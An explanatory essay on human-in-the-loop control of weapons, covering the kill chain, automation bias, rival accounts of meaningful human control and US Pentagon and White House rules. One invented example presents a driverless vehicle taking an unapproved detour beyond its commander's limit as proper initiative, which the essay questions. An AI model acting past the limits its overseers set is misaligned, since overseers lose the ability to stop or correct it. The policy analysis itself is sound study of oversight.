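# Human-in-the-loop control of weapons: what it means, and whether manual skill carries over to software decisions

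## How a person approves an attack through software

Under human-in-the-loop control, a weapon system cannot attack until a person approves. Armed forces and governments often promise this for drones, missiles and software that helps choose targets. The person who approves may never touch a control stick. Software marks a vehicle or building on a screen and proposes an attack, and the person accepts or rejects it.

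Some of the people who approve attacks through software first learned to fly aircraft by hand. Whether that skill helps them depends on what they still have to do once software has taken over part of the attack.

### The steps of an attack

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Staffs plan attacks in advance when there is time. For targets that turn up too late for the plan, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) lays down six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Officers call the sequence the kill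 chain.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. To fix it, analysts turn more sensors on the object, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for an attack. Sensors then track it, and if they lose it, the staff may have to go back a step or two. Officers make the decision itself in the "target" step. They choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of places they may not strike, estimate the harm to civilians, and obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this step can take longer than any other. To engage, someone confirms once more that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. The last step is to assess whether the attack worked and whether the target needs another.

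In *It's About Time*, Benitez (2017) recounts that someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. Commanders re-routed a bomber at 2:48 and it had bombed the site by 3 p.m., so about four-fifths of the hour passed before the bomber turned towards the target.

Much military software is built for those earlier minutes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collects reported uses of it. Some programs nominate people as targets because their movements resemble those of existing suspects. Others track a target's location and alert an operator, suggest a suitable weapon, or help to estimate the damage afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun doubt that such software yet has much influence on a campaign's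 overall goals. More importantly, they argue that a decision to use force can begin long before the attack, when a program determines which potential targets a person sees at all.

### Approving an attack and vetoing one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) and many states define it in nearly those words. The user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2021). Such a weapon need not contain artificial intelligence (AI); some classifications include landmines.

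A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Blanchard and Bruun compare what happens when such a system and an autonomous weapon each mistake a civilian for a combatant. The autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, while the decision-support system's mistake harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is therefore the safeguard, and is also legally responsible for the result. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system, not the system, must comply with the law.

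A weapon system that is neither fully autonomous nor merely advisory can involve a person in two ways. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it in time. If the operator fails to respond because of distraction, six alerts on the screen, or a jammed radio link, the attack goes ahead only in the second case. Some writers add "human out of the loop" for weapons that give nobody a chance to intervene. Outlook India, in an October 2026 overview, cautions that these terms are not agreed legal categories.

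The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from operator-supervised autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but its software may detect targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but the operator can end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates the first category with "in the loop" and the second with "on the loop".

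The same weapon can have an operator in the loop or on the loop. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. The manufacturer Anduril marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts that operator in the loop. The operator's role can therefore depend on a setting or a standing order, and orders can change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report on NDTV, the revision describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with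 human monitoring". How much control an approval must involve to count as "meaningful" is a separate dispute.

### Four stages of automation

The loop terms concern only the moment just before the weapon fires. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model that covers the work leading up to that moment. It divides what a person or a machine does in any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all, independently of the others.

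In an attack, a drone that points its own camera automates the gathering of information. Software that labels a shape as a truck automates analysis. A program that ranks three trucks and proposes one as the target automates part of the choice, and an autopilot that steers the final dive automates the action. Two weapons with a human in the loop can therefore leave their operators with very different jobs. One operator might study raw video and use software only to fly the missile, while another sees a ranked list that software made from data no person has looked at.

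For the same reason, an operator learns little from a single score for how autonomous a weapon is. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, made a similar complaint in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), saying that a drone has several levels of automation on any one mission, which differ by task and even by phase of flight.

### The same attack, flown twice

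Suppose a drone team has orders to destroy a military truck several kilometres away, at the edge of a wood. The pilot could fly a small explosive drone by hand, watching the video from its camera. Alternatively, software could fly the drone, detect the truck and prompt an operator for confirmation. This second arrangement is a form of supervisory control, in which a person directs a system by goals and commands while automation does the moment-to-moment steering.

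| Step | What the person does when flying by hand | What the person does when software detects and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Steers to the wood and searches the video | Draws a search area on a map and waits |
| Identify | Notices a shape and works out that it is the truck | Looks at the shape that the software has outlined and judges whether the label fits |
| Track | Keeps the truck in view while steering | Watches the software hold the truck in view |
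| Decide | Checks the order, the rules and the surroundings, and obtains clearance | Makes the same checks, obtains clearance, then presses "confirm" or "reject" |
| Attack | Steers the dive and corrects for wind; can turn away until the last moment | Watches the dive; can abort only if the design allows it and the radio link holds |
| Assess | Studies the last images or flies a second drone over the site | Studies the same images, perhaps beside a damage estimate from software |

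Real systems fall between the columns. Just Security reports that operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, did most of the flying and handed over control only for the final dive. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described new interceptor drones that guide themselves once the operator has selected the target and given the command.

The right-hand column contains almost no handwork. The person must still check the surroundings and the rules, and still needs to recognise a truck. They must also judge a claim made by software, which the hand-flying pilot never had to do. That software can fail in ways that a human spotter would not. Cummings gave the example of a computer-vision system that read a stop sign as a speed limit because of a few pieces of tape on the sign.

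The time for judgment also changes. A pilot who flies by hand has had the wood in view for minutes before deciding and can abandon the attack by steering away. The supervisor may first look at the scene properly when the request appears. That request is a decision point, a moment when software asks or allows a person to accept, reject, change or stop a proposed action. Hand flying has a drawback too, because steering competes for the pilot's attention in the seconds when a child might walk out from behind the truck.

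Even when a person flies a drone by hand, software may choose the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then apparently picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and specialists reached that view from the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

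### How a person at the screen can go wrong

One of the main errors named in research on automation is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. A quick glance may be enough if the software errs once in a hundred thousand cases, but reckless if it errs once in twenty.

Automation bias means following a wrong automated recommendation, or missing a problem because the automation did not report it. In the invented attack, a supervisor makes the first mistake by confirming an ambulance because its label reads "truck", and the second by overlooking a minibus beside the truck because the software drew no outline around it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, stresses that people over-rely on machines even when other evidence contradicts the output, and argues that putting a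 human in the loop can therefore create a false sense of security.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting sound automated advice because it comes from a machine. A supervisor with this habit rejects the correct label on the real truck. Trust underlies all these errors. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat it as an attitude that affects how far people rely on a machine. A good supervisor needs trust that rises and falls with the software's actual performance, and simply making operators more suspicious would replace one error with another.

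### Three versions of the skill claim

Manual skill here means practised perceptual and motor skill, such as flying by stick, tracking or aiming. Cognitive skill is practised skill in keeping track of a situation, diagnosing faults and choosing what to do. Transfer of training is the effect that learning one task has on how well someone performs another, and it can be positive, zero or negative. It would be negative if, for example, years of steering the last seconds of a dive had taught a pilot to put off the final decision until the software no longer accepts an abort.

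The belief that skill at flying helps a person supervise an aircraft is mostly implicit in how armed forces select and train people. Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, the plan for a drone-training experiment, says that American military drone pilots typically attend a general flight school before training on their particular aircraft, and that this sequence changed little as the aircraft took over more of the flying. The Duke researchers treated the value of the manual skills taught in flight school as an open question. Flight school may have other purposes, such as teaching pilots to share airspace with crewed aircraft. In its directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires the services to certify operators, with training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics so that they can exercise judgment. That requirement does not mention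 skill at flying or aiming, and the directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Manual skill itself may improve decisions at a supervisory screen by training perception. Someone who has flown hundreds of approaches by hand may read height, speed and distance from a video image at a glance, and so may see sooner that an outlined "truck" is too small to be one. For someone who is steering, manual skill can also free attention for decisions. In Cummings's account of expertise, people who master basic skills free mental resources for rules, then for knowledge, and finally for expert judgment under uncertainty. At a supervisory screen, however, the autopilot has already freed that attention for both novices and veterans.

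A more modest version of the claim is that manual experience helps because it teaches a person about aircraft, sensors and battle. A former pilot knows how a camera behaves in low sun, where a ridge will cut the radio link, and how soldiers disguise vehicles, and can therefore recognise an implausible recommendation. This version fits the Pentagon's demand that operators understand the limits of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions. It also weakens the case for flight school, since people can learn such things from recorded missions, simulators or a tour as an intelligence analyst, and the Duke researchers note that traditional pilot training is slow and expensive. If this version is true and the first is false, a commander choosing screen operators should test candidates' knowledge and ignore their flying skill.

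The last version of the claim is that manual skill matters only when automation fails and the person must take over. If a drone's navigation fails in a narrow street, someone must fly it manually at once, and a person who has only ever set points on a map cannot learn to do that in ten seconds. The Duke team itself expected extra manual training to help in such abnormal conditions and to make no difference in normal ones. But a takeover helps only if the person controls the aircraft better than the computer does. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn quotes the instruction in their flight manual to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. A takeover also needs a working link. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight and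 continue to the target after losing the pilot's signal, but no pilot could have taken control of them at that point, however skilled.

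## What makes human control meaningful

An operator who approves every attack without studying the screen is still in the loop, but lacks what is usually called meaningful human control, which is control that is more than nominal. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on human oversight of AI in general, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that a person in the loop also needs capacity, information and authority to make that position effective. Scholars and campaigners disagree about what meaningful human control requires and who has to supply it.

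### Control over each attack

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament organisation Article 36, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, when he called for such control over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats by Roff and Moyes, bases this demand on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

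Roff and Moyes then list what control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must start the attack while that information is still current, and identifiable people must answer for the result. Timely intervention must also be possible. It may come from another system or process, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so it does not always require an alert operator who can react quickly.

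Roff and Moyes have a legal reason for counting attack by attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters expected a human judgment about each attack, at the level of the fighting. On their reading, a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Otherwise an armed force could call a week of strikes across a province one "attack", and its commander would approve it knowing almost nothing about most of the places hit.

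Nobody has settled what counts as one attack. It can include several uses of force against several objects, but Roff and Moyes concede that how close together these must be in space and time is an open question. They argue that this is why a separate requirement of control is needed, because without one, armed forces can stretch the meaning of "attack" as weapons gain range and endurance. They also accept that it is hard to specify how much information or predictability is "sufficient", and they leave that to political negotiation. Two honest officers could therefore apply their list to the same weapon and disagree, which makes it a poor test, though it is still a good set of questions.

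Roff later complained that both governments and campaigners had misread the idea. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay written after a conference in Vienna, she insists that control means the processes and rules people create. She says it never meant physical control of the weapon or a button press for every shot, and points out that no archer controls an arrow after releasing it. She reports that Moyes privately described the phrase as a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. Her essay puts more weight on institutions than the 2016 paper, which insisted on legal judgment close to the fighting.

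### Informed decisions and tested weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed a shorter standard. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed force must have trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

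Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that fits weapons already in use. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) quotes their objection to definitions divorced from "the reality of warfare" and from weapons that soldiers have long considered acceptable. An artillery crew that shells coordinates behind a hill, for example, never sees the target. If that crew lacks meaningful control, so do many other soldiers whose weapons nobody proposes to ban.

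But current practice may fall short. Officers who have worked with target software for a year may come to regard a label and a percentage as enough information, and the standard sets no fixed minimum that would rule this out. One reply is that a stricter rule could push commanders towards worse weapons. Roff argues that it would be perverse to prefer an unguided mortar or bomb to a more accurate autonomous system merely because a person fired it. This argument defeats the demand that a person fire every weapon, but it leaves open how much an operator must know before a decision counts as informed.

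### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action when it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

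Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, when a commander wants to spare ambulances, a drone tracks that reason if it breaks off its attack when an ambulance drives up. It fails to do so if it dives anyway, even if an operator approved the dive seconds earlier. Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person could be the operator, a commander or an engineer.

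It is hard to decide whose reasons count, because a designer, a general and an operator may want different things. A weapon could also follow a brutal commander's reasons perfectly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), writing about cars that switch between manual and automatic driving, addressed part of this problem by ordering reasons according to their distance from the action, from a driver's immediate intention to a society's wish for safe roads. A defender of the theory can accept that the brutal commander is in control, and add that this is why a court can punish him. The practical problem is harder, because no test before deployment can cover every fact that ought to stop an attack.

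### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, derive the person's role from three objections to autonomous weapons. First, software can misread a scene in ways an attentive soldier would not, so a person must serve as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks. Second, after a wrongful killing, commanders, programmers and manufacturers could each claim only a small part in the decision, so someone must be in a position to bear legal responsibility. Third, when a machine alone decides to kill, the victim cannot appeal to a shared humanity, so the decision must belong to a moral agent.

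To say how much control this takes, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a supervising person can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks in pursuit of goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

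In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini make levels 1 and 2 the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Level 4 could be enough for Israel's Iron Dome, which has to shoot down incoming rockets faster than a person could approve each shot. Level 3 could be enough if people chose the target during planning, because the approver would only have to check that nothing important had changed. A weapon that learns, loiters or operates in a swarm is harder to predict and would normally need level 1 or 2.

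Most people picture Level 3 when they hear that a human is in the loop, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reject it as a general policy. They argue that a person who can only accept or refuse the machine's choice has too little protection against automation bias. They also require that operators be trained to know where the software is likely to fail, and that the software present its data in a form people can understand and give reasons for its proposals. Most deep neural networks could not do this in 2019, and Amoroso and Tamburrini concluded that weapons without these features are incompatible with meaningful control.

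Armed forces buy such software largely for its speed, which a strict default would sacrifice. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy a control requirement. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the slower pace as a benefit because it keeps most attacks within human reaction times, and their exceptions cover defence against rockets. Level 2 is a weaker point in their scheme, because an operator who picks one target from a list of three may rely on the software as heavily as one who approves a single proposal. The levels are defined by who chooses the target and don't account for how long that person has to think.

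### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong person. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that does not state the organisation's official position, she describes an F-16 pilot whose mission is to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

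Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and a computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot will probably never see the compound through the cloud, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

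Under Article 36's "fire" button premise, this pilot may lack meaningful control, even though the aircraft has a crew and the mission is routine. One could also argue that the pilot's decision is informed because the briefing was good. Ekelhof thinks this is the wrong debate. Many people share control over the attack at several points in the process, and she would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. The pilot's manual skill gets the aircraft to the release point, but people on the ground judge that the compound is a lawful target.

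Shared control can leave a gap late in the process. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop" view, under which commanders exercise control while planning. If civilians arrive after planning ends, the state still owes them care but may have nobody able to change what happens, and they cite a similar criticism by the ICRC. Ekelhof would answer that control includes every phase, and that a pilot who hunts for unplanned targets may have a much larger legal role than the one in her example. She also warns that rules written without regard to how armed forces choose targets could weaken existing law. Her account describes military practice better than the others do, but on its own it sets no minimum level of control, and an organisation can divide control among so many people that nobody has enough to stop a bad attack.

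### Oversight before launch, and command

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood has argued that weapons can be permissible even if nobody oversees them live. The case for such weapons relies on human judgment exercised earlier. A commander who knows that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, and confines a weapon to it for an hour, may have better grounds to expect a lawful result than an operator who glances at a blurred image.

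However, conditions can change after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can patrol an area for hours in search of targets, while civilians may enter. They also cite an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, which worked only in an autonomous mode that did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target by laser. A defender of unsupervised weapons can answer that the autonomous mode was unsuitable for Afghanistan but may be suitable at sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves would allow level 5 if the limits of space and time were so tight that every targeting decision could be reliably traced to a person. The disagreement is then mostly about how tight the limits have to be.

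Hepworth and colleagues would replace the word "control" with "command". They credit the term "meaningful human command" to Devitt (2023), who modelled advance instructions for weapons on the advance directives that patients write about their medical care. Their version follows mission command, the military practice in which a commander states a purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows urgent decisions. A commander can instead set limits in advance and remain accountable for what the machine does within them.

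They give the invented example of a commander who sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and orders it to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this afterwards. The paper treats this as proper initiative. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and if a weapon did the same, later approval could not undo a missile strike. The authors can reply that human subordinates also depart from orders to serve a commander's purpose, and that testing and certification would limit the machine's freedom. They concede, though, that people and machines do not yet share an understanding of a mission in any way that researchers can reliably measure. Until that changes, the case for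 command is much stronger for medical evacuation than for weapons.

### What each account asks of a person

| Account | What the person must know | What the person must have time for | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | The aim, the technology and the setting of the attack | Judging each attack while the information is current | Start the attack, and intervene unless another process can |
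| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough about target, weapon and context to act lawfully | A conscious decision | Use a tested weapon with proper training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | What the system can do, and that others may hold the person responsible | No set amount; the work may lie in design | Make the system respond to moral reasons |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | The software's data, reasons and likely failures | Choosing a target or, in some exceptions, checking for changes | Choose by default; refuse unlawful attacks |
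| Ekelhof | Whatever that person's part in the process requires | Vetting, often before the mission | Do one part of the work and rely on others for the rest |
| Wood | How the weapon will behave in the chosen area | Judgment before launch | Restrict the weapon or decline to use it |
| Hepworth and colleagues | The mission's purpose and the machine's limits | Giving orders and answering reports | Set limits and accept the risk |

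### Thirty targets an hour

An operator who approves 30 proposed targets an hour without breaks has two minutes for each. Her screen might show an outlined vehicle, a label, a confidence score and an estimate of civilian harm, and she can approve or reject. She is in the loop, but she may not be an independent check. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a judgment independently of the system or through it. If everything she knows about a vehicle comes from the software that proposed it, she can catch few of the software's mistakes.

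Suppose first that the vehicles are in a city, the software found them within the last hour, and nobody else has examined them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject the arrangement at any speed, because it is level 3 and none of their suggested exceptions fits. Whether it meets Horowitz and Scharre's standard depends on the picture. Two minutes may be enough to recognise a tank in an empty car park, but it is hardly enough to establish who is inside a van. Roff and Moyes would probably regard her as merely pressing a "fire" button. If all 30 vehicles formed one convoy, however, they would first have to decide whether she was approving 30 attacks or one.

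Ekelhof would worry that nobody earlier in the process has shared the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the presence of an ambulance would have stopped the attack. At this pace, the answer depends largely on the software, so the system could fail the tracking condition even if a commander understood it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Under the argument for unsupervised weapons, her approvals matter little, but the commander needed good reason beforehand to expect the software to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, which is hard to have in a crowded city.

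If the targets were instead 30 military buildings that analysts and lawyers had spent weeks vetting, the operator would compare a fresh image of each building with an older one and look for signs of civilians. Ekelhof could accept this, and so could Amoroso and Tamburrini if states had agreed on the exception for planned targets. Horowitz and Scharre's standard also seems achievable. Roff and Moyes would still want someone close to each attack to judge it, which the operator might now be able to do. Hepworth and colleagues could go further and let certified software look for the changes and report to the commander only when it found one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object, because their exception for planned targets still requires a person's approval.

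Slowing the work to six targets an hour would give her ten minutes for each. In the city, that might satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, or Roff and Moyes, if she could use the time to look at other sources. It would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who object to her role as well as her workload.

### Whose competence matters

A more capable operator would improve the city case by some of these authors' standards and barely affect it by others'. Horowitz and Scharre's standard depends on her most, since it consists largely of what trained operators know and decide. Roff and Moyes's also depends on her whenever she is the one judging the individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini want her well trained, but training her better would never turn level 3 into level 2.

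Ekelhof spreads the demands of human control across analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots. Wood's position and meaningful human command place most of them on the commander who sets the limits and the engineers who must predict what the machine will do within those limits. Hepworth and colleagues therefore want commanders to train with the machines and learn their limitations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is compatible with either view, because the person who understands the system may be an operator or a designer.

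Whether manual skill prepares people for software decisions therefore matters mainly if Horowitz and Scharre, or Roff and Moyes, are right about where control lies. They ask for knowledge of the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and for a conscious judgment about them, but not for skill at flying or aiming as such. A former pilot would be a better operator by their standards only if years of hand flying had improved that knowledge or judgment. If control lies mostly with commanders and designers, choosing screen operators for their flying skill would do little to secure it, even if the skill carried over.

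## What governments and treaty talks require of the operator

Governments have mostly avoided choosing between these standards, and their texts require less of the operator than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not mention meaningful human control.

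### Judgment without approval of each attack

A weapon meets that requirement if its design lets people exercise judgment over the use of force, which is broader than the choice of a single target. The judgment may be a commander's rather than an operator's, so a commander who limits a weapon to a stretch of sea for an hour may have exercised it before launch. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "target selection" but not "appropriate".

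The directive contains a procedure for admitting weapons that attack without case-by-case approval, so the Pentagon expected to field them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the services field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 standard of informed decisions and tested weapons, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when it was revised. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

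Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. The services may use operator-supervised ones to defend bases, crewed vehicles and deployed drones, for example by shooting down a salvo of rockets, as long as the targets are equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a loophole. It also cited a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either the services had built nothing that required it, or they had classified weapons as exempt too readily. A legislative provision in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, would require the secretary to notify congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

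Semi-autonomous weapons, the class with an operator in the loop, are also exempt from the senior review. If their operators select a group of targets, it must be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not just a model of tank. An operator who approves a whole column of tanks with one press has therefore used a semi-autonomous weapon, but one who tells a drone to attack any tank of one model in a valley has activated an autonomous weapon.

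The definition sets no minimum time for the operator to look at a target and doesn't require that she see anything besides the software's outline. The operator who approved 30 targets an hour would meet it, as long as she made the final selection. The weapons that rely most on the person at the screen are therefore exempt from the Pentagon's most senior review. The department can answer that these weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. It can also answer that a person's decision is itself a safeguard, but this assumes that the operator can catch the software's errors.

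### What the screen must show and the operator must learn

The U.S. Department of Defense sets three requirements for the interface so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

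In the attack on the truck at the edge of the wood, such a screen would show that the software was tracking the truck and that the dive would not begin until the operator pressed "confirm". It would not have to show her a second image or any evidence that the label "truck" might be wrong. Another clause requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and data sources, but those people could be engineers rather than the operator.

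The training rules concern knowledge and judgment. The services must certify operators. They must also periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. If a weapon needs senior review, the reviewing officials must verify before fielding that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment.

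This demonstration is the closest the directive comes to a test of the operator, and it has no pass mark. One service could test crews with false labels hidden among correct ones, while another could show officials a syllabus and an exercise in which nothing goes wrong. Testers have a good argument for the harder trial, because the directive counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of system failure, and the services must make failures less likely. By that definition, a weapon system is failing when a misleading screen leads its operator to approve the wrong targets.

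A separate Pentagon project may have more influence on who becomes an operator. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders set 4 December as the date for giving the services guidance on robotics career fields. Career fields shape whom a service recruits and how it trains them, so the guidance could affect whether future drone operators start at flight school.

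### American rules in preparation

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

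Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop can do both, so the definition does not require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. The memorandum also orders a curriculum within 120 days to teach personnel about AI's current capabilities and limitations and how to use it according to official guidance. The curriculum is for intelligence staff as well as the armed forces, and the memorandum does not describe what someone approving an attack must be able to do.

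Suppliers have tried to set their own conditions on the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took action in February and March 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Trump's memorandum now tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. If the agencies succeed, a requirement for human approval will have to come from the government's own rules.

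The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 points towards less human approval. In addition to the planned move to AI that acts under human monitoring, the doctrine has a new chapter on the future, which warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted by Bloomberg on NDTV. The doctrine also cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

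Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes future practice. The assurance is narrower than it sounds, because the official did not define "critical operational decisions" and the existing directive allows some weapons to select and attack targets without approval. The Patriot air-defence system also has an auto-fire mode, which is consistent with the official's statement only if the Pentagon does not count Patriot's software as AI.

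Congress may add firmer requirements. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it means. The Arms Control Association reports that systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. They would also have to supply adequate monitoring data, record the data and logic behind target selection, and include a fail-safe that enables manual control.

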